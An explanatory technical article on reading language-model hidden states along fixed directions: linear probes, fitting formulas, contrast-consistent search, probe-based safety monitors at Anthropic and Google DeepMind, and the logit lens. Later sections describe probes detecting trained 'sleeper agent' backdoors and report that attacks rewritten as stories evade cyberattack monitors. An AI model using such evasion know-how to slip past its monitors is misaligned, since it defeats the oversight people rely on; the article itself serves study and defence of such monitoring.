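# Reading a model's hidden state along a fixed direction: linear probes, lenses and the libraries that support them

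## Hidden states, directions and the score a reading returns

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. After each layer, the model has a long list of numbers for each piece of text, called the hidden state. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work internally, try to work out what the hidden state encodes. Many of their methods rely on one operation. The researcher takes a hidden state h and a fixed vector w with the same number of entries, multiplies them entry by entry, sums the products and adds a constant b. This gives a single number, the score s = w·h + b. Researchers treat a high score as a sign that h encodes some property, such as the text being about France or having a hostile tone. They call w a direction because its orientation matters more than its length.

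### One token's path through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens. A token is a string of characters that may be a word, a punctuation mark or a fragment. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model then looks up a learned vector for each number, called the token's embedding. The embedding of "bat" is the same in every text, so it may mix features of sport with features of animals.

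The layers sort this out. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix, takes a weighted average of the results over positions, and multiplies that average by a second matrix. In this way it carries information from one position to another: if "baseball" came earlier in the text, the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features. The MLP works on each position separately and applies a nonlinear function between two matrix multiplications. Both parts add their output to the vector already there. With aₖ for the attention output of layer k and mₖ for its MLP output,

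hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + aₖ + mₖ, and so hₖ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + … + (aₖ + mₖ),

where h₀ is the embedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It does no processing of its own; layers communicate by adding to it and by taking their inputs from it. Because a dot product distributes over a sum, any score w·hₖ splits in the same way into one amount for each component that contributed.

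After the last layer, n, the model normalises the vector. Standard layer normalisation subtracts the average of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry; many recent models use a variant that leaves out the subtraction. Next comes the unembedding, a matrix U with one row for every token in the vocabulary. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the whole final step in one line:

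p = softmax(U · norm(hₙ)),

where softmax turns the tokens' scores, called logits, into probabilities that add up to one. So the model itself ends with a large number of readings along fixed directions, one per token.

Which vector a researcher reads depends on the model's architecture. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel on the same normalised input, so it has 29 states to read, one for the embedding and one for each of its 28 layers. ModernBERT runs the MLP after attention, so each layer yields two states. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) explains that BERT and RoBERTa normalise after each addition rather than before each part. Their stream is therefore not a plain sum.

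Individual entries of the residual stream have no special meaning. Rotating the whole space, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, changes the entries without affecting the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions in the stream rather than meaningful coordinates.

### The score, the cosine and the mean

Real hidden states have hundreds to tens of thousands of entries, but two are enough to show how the score behaves. Let w = (0.6, 0.8), b = −3 and h = (4, 3). Then w·h = 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8 and s = 1.8. If a positive score means "present", the property is present.

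The dot product depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as the angle θ between them: w·h = ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos θ. Here w has length 1 and h has length 5, so the cosine is 4.8/5 = 0.96. Halving the hidden state to (2, 1.5) leaves the cosine at 0.96 but lowers the score to 2.4 − 3 = −0.6, which flips the verdict. Conversely, the state (8, 0) has a cosine of only 0.6 but the same score as (4, 3), 1.8. The two states differ by (4, −3), which is perpendicular to w, and moving perpendicular to w doesn't change the score.

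The choice between the dot product and the cosine depends on why the length of h varies. If the length of h along w reflects how strongly a property is present, the cosine discards that information. For this reason, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, scale their directions to length one but leave the hidden state unscaled. However, the dot product also includes variation in length that is unrelated to the property.

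Hidden states are rarely centred on zero. For example, suppose their mean is (5, 5), with states that have the property near (5.6, 5.8) and states that lack it near (4.4, 4.2). Their dot products with w are 8 and 6, so with b = 0 both count as "present". The cosines are also hard to tell apart, at 0.992 and 0.986, because both vectors point mostly towards the common mean. Subtracting the mean first changes both the dot products and the cosines to +1 and −1. Setting b = −7 gives the same scores without subtracting the mean, but no added constant does this for the cosines. Saurez and colleagues subtract the mean when they build directions for individual countries, to remove what all country tokens share, such as the property of being a country.

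The threshold is chosen separately from the direction. Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts at a given threshold. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen example with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen example without it, with ties counting half. Suppose three examples with the property score 8, 7 and 5, and three without it score 6, 4 and 3. Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.89. With a threshold of 0, all six count as "present" and the accuracy is 50%; with a threshold of 4.5, it is 83%. An AUC of 0.5 means that the scores rank the examples no better than chance, and an AUC near 0 means that w points the wrong way. A high AUC does not guarantee that a threshold chosen on one set of texts will work on another, because a shift in the mean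 moves every score without changing their order.

Either figure should be measured on examples that played no part in choosing w, b or the layer. Accuracy on such examples is called held-out accuracy. Perfect accuracy on the examples used for fitting may mean nothing, because in 4,096 dimensions, a common size for a hidden state, a linear rule can reproduce any yes-or-no labelling of 4,097 points unless the points line up in some special way. Accuracy also needs a baseline, since a rule that always answers "absent" is right 95% of the time when 95% of the examples lack the property.

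### The choices behind a reading

Besides w and the threshold, a researcher has to choose a layer, a token position and how to handle normalisation. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) finds that experiments on sentiment, political perspective and truthfulness mostly get their clearest readings in the middle of a network. One broad study of a 28-layer model got its best results at layer 15. But existing theory explains linear structure in the last layer, just before the unembedding. The survey lists this mismatch as an open problem.

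The score can depend on the token position at which the hidden state is read, because a model that predicts the next token computes each hidden state from only the current and earlier tokens. At "bat", a reading can reflect an earlier "baseball" but not a "cave" that comes two words later. A reading along the same w at the end of the sentence may return a different score.

Normalisation includes dividing by length, which turns (4, 3) and (2, 1.5) into the same vector, so they get the same score. The score of a normalised state therefore behaves much like a cosine, apart from the subtraction of the average and the learned scale and shift. The rows of the unembedding were trained on normalised states, and applying them to raw states changes the size of the scores from one text to the next.

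### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this assumes that the hidden state represents the property in a form that can be read along a direction. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and most later work starts from the version in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). In that version, each feature of the input, such as "is about cats", has its own vector aᵢ, and when several features are present with strengths z₁, z₂ and so on, the hidden state is z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … . The features may be complicated functions of the text, but the hidden state must be a linear function of the features. The main argument for the hypothesis is that layers begin by multiplying their input by a matrix, so the next layer can read a feature stored along a direction in a single step.

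The claim that features lie along directions has a strong and a weak version. The strong version, that every feature a network uses lies along a direction, is almost certainly false for transformer language models, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. A single direction across that circle can pick out the day at one end, but it gives similar scores to pairs of days on either side of that day. The weak version, that some features lie along directions, has a lot of support, but no counterexample can refute it because it doesn't specify which features do.

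Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. Their best illustration is a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear classifiers fitted to its hidden states were only 62–75% accurate at telling black discs from white ones. Accuracy rose to 99% when the labels were instead "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. Only the labels had changed, so anyone who had stopped at the first labelling would have wrongly concluded that the model stores the board nonlinearly.

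The word "linear" is also somewhat imprecise. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. This affects the choice between dot product and cosine. Rotating the space preserves every cosine, but stretching it along one axis changes the angles, even though a suitably adjusted w can still read the same information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. That seems right, and it means the approximation needs to be tested for each property.

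### Superposition and interference

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but a text can be about far more than d things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues proposed that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, an arrangement called superposition. The number of such directions can grow exponentially with d. In one of their experiments, a tiny network was trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present together, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

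When a model stores features along directions that are not orthogonal, one feature can change the score for another, which is called interference. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates this with the features "cat" and "happy". Suppose the model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), and a researcher reads "cat" with w = (1, 0), the same direction the model uses to store it. A cheerful text without any cats has the hidden state (0.6, 0.8), so its "cat" score is 0.6. It ranks above a text that is faintly about cats, with strength 0.5, which scores 0.5.

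In this case there is a cure. The direction w = (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for "happy". The best direction for reading a feature is therefore not, in general, the direction along which the model stores it. What it must be perpendicular to is the storage directions of the other features. But the cure runs out once features outnumber dimensions. Add a feature "formal" stored along (0, 1), and the corrected w gives it −0.75, so a formal text about cats scores only 0.25. No direction in the plane is perpendicular to both "happy" and "formal". In general the score for feature i is

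sᵢ = z₁(wᵢ·a₁) + z₂(wᵢ·a₂) + … ,

and every term other than the i-th is interference, which can raise the score or lower it.

Superposition works only when few features are present at once, and Garg and colleagues worked out how few. If at most k of m possible features are present in any one text, a nonlinear decoder can recover them all from on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions, a classical result. A linear reading needs far more dimensions. About k²·log m are enough, and no arrangement of the features works with fewer than the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k). Linear readings need more because k small errors can add up in the same score, so each must stay below 1/k of the total acceptable error. Ignoring logarithms, ten times as many simultaneous features require ten times the dimensions with a nonlinear decoder and a hundred times with a linear one. A model could therefore store its features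 linearly but in too few dimensions for linear readings to recover them.

It has not been proven that large language models use superposition. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues point out that this can also happen when there are no more features than neurons.

### Does the architecture favour linear readings?

Saurez and colleagues argue that features are linearly readable because transformers pass information through linear interfaces, such as the unembedding and the pair of matrices in an attention head that moves a vector from one position to another. According to their theorem, any feature decoded through such an interface must occupy a subspace that stays the same across contexts. This follows because, if a linear readout w recovers the feature, the hidden states from two contexts with the same feature value must have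 the same dot product with w, so any difference between them is orthogonal to w.

The argument covers only "communicable" features, which are defined partly by the condition that a linear interface can recover their value. It therefore shows that linearly readable features are readable in the same way everywhere, but not that a given property is linearly readable. The formal set-up also computes logits directly from the last hidden state, leaving out the final normalisation. With normalisation included, the readout is linear only up to a factor that changes with the text, so equal outputs no longer imply equal dot products. Saurez and colleagues themselves exclude features that act through nonlinear routes, such as the computation of attention weights, and they leave open when the shared subspace shrinks to a single direction.

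Their experiment is more informative than the theorem. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced the linear unembedding with an MLP. The model reached about 95% accuracy on validation data, but a linear classifier trained on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. Guessing would give about 1%, so the linear classifier recovered some of the information the MLP used but missed most of it. In some runs with other random seeds, the model arranged its numbers in a circle, and the linear classifier succeeded too. The model could therefore learn a linear structure but did not always do so. Every ordinary transformer has MLPs between its layers, so the information passed to an MLP could in principle take a form that no single direction captures.

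The source of the direction w determines what a score along it is evidence about. Saurez and colleagues take the model's hidden state for "France", subtract the mean over several countries, and use the result as the direction for recognising "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama 3 8B this method sorted descriptions of five countries with 83% accuracy, but that figure is flattering because it comes from the best of the model's many attention heads. Linear probes obtain w by fitting it to examples that people have labelled. The logit lens takes it from the unembedding, and a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them, has such a direction in its final layer, the reward head. The arithmetic is the same each time, but the score is evidence about the labels if w was fitted to them, and about a token if w is a row of the unembedding.

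## Directions learned from labelled examples

To fit a linear probe, a researcher needs texts labelled for the property of interest. The fit leaves the model unchanged and yields only a direction w and a constant b.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used a typical procedure to look for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. They filled templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" with correct and incorrect names, and labelled each statement true or false. They then ran the model on every statement and stored the hidden state at one layer and one token position. For Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, they chose layer 15 and the full stop that ends the statement. They based this choice on an earlier experiment, in which they copied hidden states from a prompt with a true statement into a prompt with a false one. Copies made at the end of the statement changed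 the model's true-or-false answer. The full stop was a better place to read than the last word, where the states sometimes differed mainly because the words differed.

Next they fitted w on a random 80% of a dataset. They could put the threshold at zero because they had subtracted the mean from each dataset (other researchers choose the threshold on a separate validation set). Finally, they measured the probe's accuracy on the other 20%, and then on whole datasets about other subjects.

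The number of labelled examples varies widely. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) needed as few as 64 prompts per concept, while *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) used 86,800 labelled texts to detect harmful requests.

### Three formulas for the direction

The most common way to fit w is logistic regression. It turns the score into a probability,

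p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ),

so a score of 0 gives 0.5 and a score of 2 gives 0.88. The fit looks for the w and b that minimise the sum of −log p over the examples with label 1 and −log(1 − p) over those with label 0. With y for the label, each step of the search adds a small multiple of (y − p)h to w for every example. An example with label 1 and a current probability of 0.2 therefore pulls w towards its hidden state with weight 0.8, while one that already has a probability of 0.99 hardly matters. The final direction depends mostly on the difficult cases.

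If some w separates the examples perfectly, as usually happens when the hidden state has more entries than there are examples, the loss has no minimum, because making such a w longer always lowers it further. As training continues, the direction of w gradually approaches the one that separates the classes with the widest margin. Researchers keep w from growing indefinitely by stopping early or adding a penalty on its length.

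A simpler method needs no search. Let μ₁ be the mean hidden state of the examples with label 1 and μ₀ the mean of the others. The direction is the difference of class means,

w = δ = μ₁ − μ₀,

and b = −w·(μ₁ + μ₀)/2 puts the threshold halfway between the two means.

The third method corrects δ for the way the states scatter around their class means. The researcher subtracts from each hidden state the mean of its own class and computes the covariance matrix Σ of what remains. The direction is then

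w = Σ⁻¹δ.

Linear discriminant analysis, which the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1936, finds a direction by multiplying the difference between the class means by the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ. If the states in each class follow a normal distribution with the same Σ, no other direction gives higher accuracy. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds this direction when the classes share a covariance and the data are unlimited. With limited data, Σ is hard to estimate. For 4,096 dimensions it has over eight million distinct entries, and with fewer examples than dimensions the estimate has no inverse unless the researcher adds a positive constant to its diagonal.

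### An example with correlated noise

Suppose the hidden state has two entries and the two classes are equally common, with means (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0). The difference of means is δ = (1, 0). Within each class, the entries are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation 0.8.

With a threshold halfway between the two classes' mean scores, the accuracy is Φ(D/(2S)), where D is the distance between those means, S is the standard deviation of the scores within a class, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Along (1, 0), D and S are both 1, so the accuracy is Φ(0.5), or 69%.

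The corrected direction is Σ⁻¹δ = (2.78, −2.22), which is proportional to (1, −0.8). The distance D along (1, −0.8) is still 1, because the classes don't differ in the second entry. But the variance of the scores is now 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, so S is 0.6 and the accuracy rises to Φ(0.83), or about 80%.

The second entry has the same distribution in both classes, so a probe that used it alone would do no better than chance. It is useful because it shares most of its noise with the first entry, and subtracting it removes that noise. For example, a member of the lower class with noise (1, 1.2) has the state (0.5, 1.2). Its score along (1, 0) is 0.5, which puts it in the wrong class. Its score along (1, −0.8) is 0.5 − 0.96 = −0.46, which puts it in the correct one. A large weight on an entry, or on a neuron, therefore doesn't show that the entry or neuron encodes the property.

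The example has the same structure as superposition, where the best direction for reading "cat" was not the one along which the model stored it. If another feature overlaps with truth and varies independently of it, the difference of means still estimates the direction along which the model stores truth. Logistic regression and the corrected formula tilt away from that direction to cancel the interference. Marks and Tegmark regard this tilt as a defect when the aim is to find the model's direction for truth. The difference-of-means directions also had more effect on the model's outputs in seven of their eight comparisons.

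The tilt can also hurt accuracy on new texts. If the correlation in the example dropped from 0.8 to zero, accuracy along (1, −0.8) would fall to 65%, while accuracy along (1, 0) would stay at 69%. Marks and Tegmark therefore apply the correction only when the test and training examples come from the same dataset.

Beaglehole and colleagues compared fits on identical labels, using Llama 3.1 8B and a dataset of answers with and without invented facts. Fitting the labels 0 and 1 by least squares, which without a penalty gives a direction proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, was 92.0% accurate at the best layer, and logistic regression was 92.8% accurate. When they applied the directions learned from question answering to a more general set of responses, least squares was 78.6% accurate and logistic regression 71.0%, a difference that held-out accuracy on the original task did not predict.

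### From image classes to character traits

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the probe as a measuring tool for image classifiers. Their labels were the classes the network had learned to predict. At every layer they fitted softmax(Wh + b), which gives one direction per class, without changing the network. In ResNet-50, which has a residual stream much like a transformer's, the probes' error fell almost monotonically from 99% on the raw image to 31% after the last block.

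This improvement occurs because a linear classifier can use more of the information in deeper layers. The layers can't add information, since each one computes its output from the previous one. Alain and Bengio also probed a small, untrained network for handwritten digits and found that its random layers cut the error from 8% to 2%. A probe can therefore do well on features that training didn't produce, which is one reason later researchers compare their probes with control tasks.

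*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) uses concepts that a user chooses instead of the network's own classes. The user collects images of a concept, such as striped things, sometimes as few as 30, and a set of random images. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets by their activations at one layer. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector, v.

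Kim and colleagues used v to test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra". For each zebra image, they took the dot product of v with the gradient of the class score, which measures how the score changes when the activation moves slightly along v. The result for the class is the fraction of images for which this number is positive. Even images with nothing in common yield some vector, so they repeated the fit, typically 500 times with different random images, and kept only concepts whose fractions differed consistently from one half.

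Concept activation vectors also capture other features that the chosen images share. When Kim and colleagues built a vector from pictures of CEOs and used it to rank pictures of stripes, the top three all showed pinstripes. Most of the CEO pictures include suits, although a suit is not part of the concept of a CEO.

Marks and Tegmark used the truth or falsehood of a sentence as the label. It is less obvious why a language model would have a direction for truth than why an image classifier would have one for stripes. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on texts in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones, so knowing whether the previous statement was true helps to predict the next one. The network memorised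 individual facts within a few steps. Only much later did it learn to separate true from false linearly, and its predictions then improved further. Experiments on pretrained language models showed a similar pattern, though a toy model can establish only that a truth direction can arise this way.

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, applying the difference of means to character traits. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the researcher supplies only a plain-language description of the trait. An automatic procedure turns it into two contrasting groups of activations, and the persona vector is the difference between the groups' means. Nobody labels examples by hand, so the direction depends on how well the procedure turns the description into examples. Later work applied the same procedure to the Big Five model of personality and extracted ten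 vectors, one for each end of its five dimensions. Separate vectors allow for the possibility that introversion, for example, is not exactly opposite extraversion.

### Replacing labels with a consistency condition

People can't label examples reliably when they don't know the right answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search, which replaces labels with a condition that a representation of truth should satisfy: "yes" and "no" can't both be the correct answer to a clear question.

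For each question they write two texts, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and collect a hidden state from each. The most obvious difference between the two states is that one text ends in "yes" and the other in "no". To remove it, they subtract the mean of all "yes" states from the "yes" states and the mean of all "no" states from the "no" states. A linear probe then maps the two states to probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the respective text is true. The fit minimises the average of

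[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. A probe that always returned 0.5 would avoid this penalty, so the second term penalises it. The loss is 0.25 when p⁺ = p⁻ = 0.5, but 0.01 when p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.1.

The loss is also 0.01 when p⁺ = 0.1 and p⁻ = 0.9. It therefore fixes the direction but not its sign, so a probe that separates true from false answers perfectly might still label them all wrongly. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever sign gave the higher accuracy on each test set, so no accuracy could fall below 50%.

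Measured this way, contrast-consistent search was 71.2% accurate on average across five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt for UnifiedQA, a model built to answer questions, the accuracy of its direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of contrast-consistent search rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. So for this model at least, the hidden states still contained the right answers in a form that a linear probe could use.

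The method's weakness is that properties other than truth can also satisfy the condition. Once the difference between "yes" and "no" is removed, the search tends to find the next most prominent difference between the two texts, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that this need not be knowledge. Suppose each question comes with a character's opinion. Exactly one of the two answers agrees with that character, so a direction for "agrees with the character" has the same low loss as a direction for truth. Contrast-consistent search is a borderline case of learning without labels, because people still have to write the pairs so that only truth changes sign within them, and someone has to supply the final sign.

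Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, describe another way to obtain a probe without training it. They approximate the hidden state of a sentence such as "the actor will see the chef" with a formula that binds each word to its grammatical role, then calculate the probe for "subject" from it. Their calculated probes performed comparably to trained ones. But to fit the formula, they had to specify the subject, verb and object of every sentence, the same facts a labelled dataset would have contained.

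### What the labels leave open

Labels determine which texts the scores must separate, but leave open which difference between those texts the direction picks up. Marks and Tegmark found examples of this in their datasets of true and false statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated into true and false along opposite directions, so a probe fitted to one set would get the other backwards. In the 70-billion-parameter version, both sets separated along the same direction. For statements about cities and their negations, the directions separating true from false in the 13B model were opposite in earlier layers, roughly at right angles at layer 12, and aligned in later layers.

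To see how this can happen, suppose the model stores truth along t and close association, such as that between Paris and France, along a perpendicular direction a. Among the plain statements, the true ones contain associated names, so the difference of means (true minus false) is t + a. Among the negated statements, the false ones do ("Paris is not in France"), so the difference is t − a. The dot product of the two differences is ‖t‖² − ‖a‖². The two directions are therefore nearly opposite if association is much stronger than truth, perpendicular if the features are equally strong, and nearly the same if truth is much stronger.

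The sum of the two differences is 2t, so fitting a probe to both datasets should cancel the association. Marks and Tegmark found that adding the opposite statements did improve accuracy on other datasets. In the two larger models, probes fitted only to comparisons between numbers were over 95% accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words, though the two subjects have little in common except that statements about them can be true or false.

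Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the direction only separated probable text from improbable text. The correlation between truth and the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigned to the text was 0.85 for plain statements about cities, but −0.63 for the negated statements. Probes fitted to separate likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the datasets where truth and probability were negatively correlated, which makes it hard to explain the truth probes by probability alone. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't use their simple, uncontroversial statements to distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable", which would require statements that have some of these properties but not others.

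This difficulty is greater for a word like "deception". One researcher might label false factual statements, another insincere compliments, and a third false answers that the user had asked for. Marks and Tegmark exclude the last two from their definition of falsehood, because an insincere opinion isn't a factual error and an answer given as instructed isn't a lie. Two datasets labelled for "deception" can therefore yield different directions, each with high held-out accuracy on its own texts. The cosine between the two directions is a useful first check but not a conclusive one, since correlated noise can tilt either direction. Testing each probe on the other dataset is more informative.

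A direction sometimes carries over to cases far from its labelled examples. In 2024 Anthropic studied "sleeper agents", models it had trained to behave well until a trigger appears and then pursue a dangerous hidden goal. It built probes from generic contrasting prompts that contained no information about the trigger or the dangerous behaviour. The probes predicted when the models would act dangerously with an AUC above 0.99. This change in behaviour may be unusually easy to detect because Anthropic trained it into the models deliberately, and it is unclear whether probes built from the same prompts would detect deception that arose without such training.

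### Probes as monitors of deployed models

AI companies have begun to use probes to watch for dangerous requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's earlier system, which used separate language models to check the inputs and outputs of its assistant, Claude. The system increased the cost of running Claude by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. A probe needs much less computation because the model has already computed the hidden states, and only the dot product remains. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, with almost no additional computation.

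*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor system. A linear probe screens every exchange and sends those it flags to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. The first stage's threshold can be low because a flag there leads only to another check.

The labels used to train such a probe apply to whole exchanges, but the monitor must classify the exchange at every token as the answer appears, and the beginning of a harmful exchange is often harmless. Cunningham and colleagues changed the loss to give more weight to the tokens that matter most for the classification. They also averaged the score over a window of consecutive tokens, so that a single odd token can't cause an exchange to be flagged. Since the score is linear, this is the same as applying the probe to the window's average hidden state.

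In a test on real traffic that did not affect users, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. It used less than a fortieth as much computation as a single classifier that reads question and answer together, and an eighth as much as a two-stage system without probes. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports about 1% added computation. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-alarm rate is at most about 0.05%, but this test does not measure how many attacks the system misses.

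Google DeepMind has published error rates of both kinds. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that read the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed probes that now run in user-facing versions of Gemini. The table gives some of their results, along with those of Flash itself when prompted to classify the request.

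| Classifier | False alarms, short coding prompts | False alarms, long coding prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 5.41% |
| Selected attention probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% |
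| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% |

The first linear probe misses nearly every long attack because it averages the score over the whole text. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a malicious request of 500 tokens is less than a thousandth of what is averaged. The second probe is trained in the same way, but it keeps a running average that gives half its weight to the newest token, and returns the highest value. It finds almost all the long attacks. However, a long harmless text has many chances to produce one high value, and false alarms on long coding prompts rise to 13.55%.

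Kramár and colleagues selected a nonlinear probe. It passes each hidden state through a small neural network, then uses ten attention heads to weight the tokens within windows of ten tokens. An ordinary attention probe trained on long texts gave similar results, but cost 22 times as much to train.

Oldfield and colleagues keep the linear probe's score, w·h + b, and add readings along other fixed directions, with each added reading squared or raised to a higher power. A monitor can compute these extra terms only when the linear score is unclear. For some models and some kinds of harmful request, the extra terms raised accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe.

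A monitor's threshold depends on how heavily each kind of error is weighted. Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times the weight of a missed attack, because attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, then out of a million requests the selected probe would catch about 91 of 100 short attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only about 1.3% of its flags would be correct. Sending flagged requests to a better classifier is affordable and would be a better policy than refusing them all. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language-model classifiers. Passing the 8% of requests with intermediate scores to Flash gave a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

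Attackers can evade both classifiers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as parts of a story, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

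## Directions taken from the weights that compute a known output

Researchers have to fit a probe's direction to labelled examples. A row of the unembedding or of a reward head is already in the model, which uses it to compute an output. Such a row is a given direction. More exactly, w is a given direction for an output y if the model itself computes

y = w·norm(hₙ) + b,

where hₙ is the hidden state after the last layer, norm is the final normalisation, and w and b are fixed weights that the model uses every time it runs. Finding w takes no labels, and there is no question about what the score predicts, because the score is the output.

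By definition, w applies at one place in the network, but researchers mostly want to use it on the hidden states of earlier layers to find out when an output forms.

### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the best-known method of this kind, the logit lens, in 2020. It takes the hidden state after layer k and treats it as if it were the last one:

pₖ = softmax(U · norm(hₖ)).

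For k = n, this is the model's own prediction. For smaller k, it is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. Repeating the calculation for every k gives one prediction per layer.

In GPT-2, the early layers usually give nonsense or a word of the right grammatical type, the middle layers give a reasonable guess, and the later layers refine it. After the words "model with 175", for example, the lens first returns "million". The model's final prediction is a comma, and the actual text continued with "billion".

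In another example, a short text uses the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeats "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma" the second time, but the word ranks low in the lens's output until the last few layers. That output doesn't show whether the earlier states at that position lacked the word or held it in a form that the unembedding doesn't decode. The lens also returns a valid probability distribution for any vector, even a random one, so a valid distribution is not in itself evidence that the reading worked.

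### One direction for one choice

GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, but a researcher often cares about a single choice, such as whether a model answers "yes" or "no". Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, show that one direction is enough to read it. Write z for norm(hₙ) and uₜ for the unembedding row of token t. The log-probability of the token is uₜ·z − C, where C is the logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by. Because C is the same for every token, it cancels in a difference:

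log P(yes) − log P(no) = (u_yes − u_no)·z.

Each probability depends on z nonlinearly, but this difference, called the log-odds, is a dot product with one fixed vector.

Suppose the row for "yes" is (1, 1) and the row for "no" is (−1, 2), so the direction is w = (2, −1). For z = (2, −0.5), the logits are 1.5 and −3, and w·z is 4.5. "Yes" is therefore e⁴·⁵, or about 90, times as likely as "no", but the model may still be unlikely to answer "yes". If a third token, "maybe", has the row (3, 0), the score along w is still 4.5, but "maybe" has a logit of 6 and a probability of almost 99%, which leaves about 1% for "yes".

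Differences between rows of the unembedding matrix are easier to interpret than single rows. Adding the same vector to every row changes all the logits by the same amount, which leaves every probability unchanged. The model's predictions therefore determine the differences between rows but not the direction of any one row.

At the last layer, a researcher can get this reading without the hidden state. Some companies' interfaces return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, and subtracting one from another gives w·z exactly. Chlenski and colleagues used this to compare eleven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose hidden states are not public. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one model's log-odds typically explained 72% of the variance in another's. But when they removed single sentences from the prompts and measured how much the log-odds changed, one model's changes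 typically explained only 45% of the variance in another's. Two models can therefore agree on an answer while relying on different parts of the text, and an exact reading of the output doesn't show whether they do.

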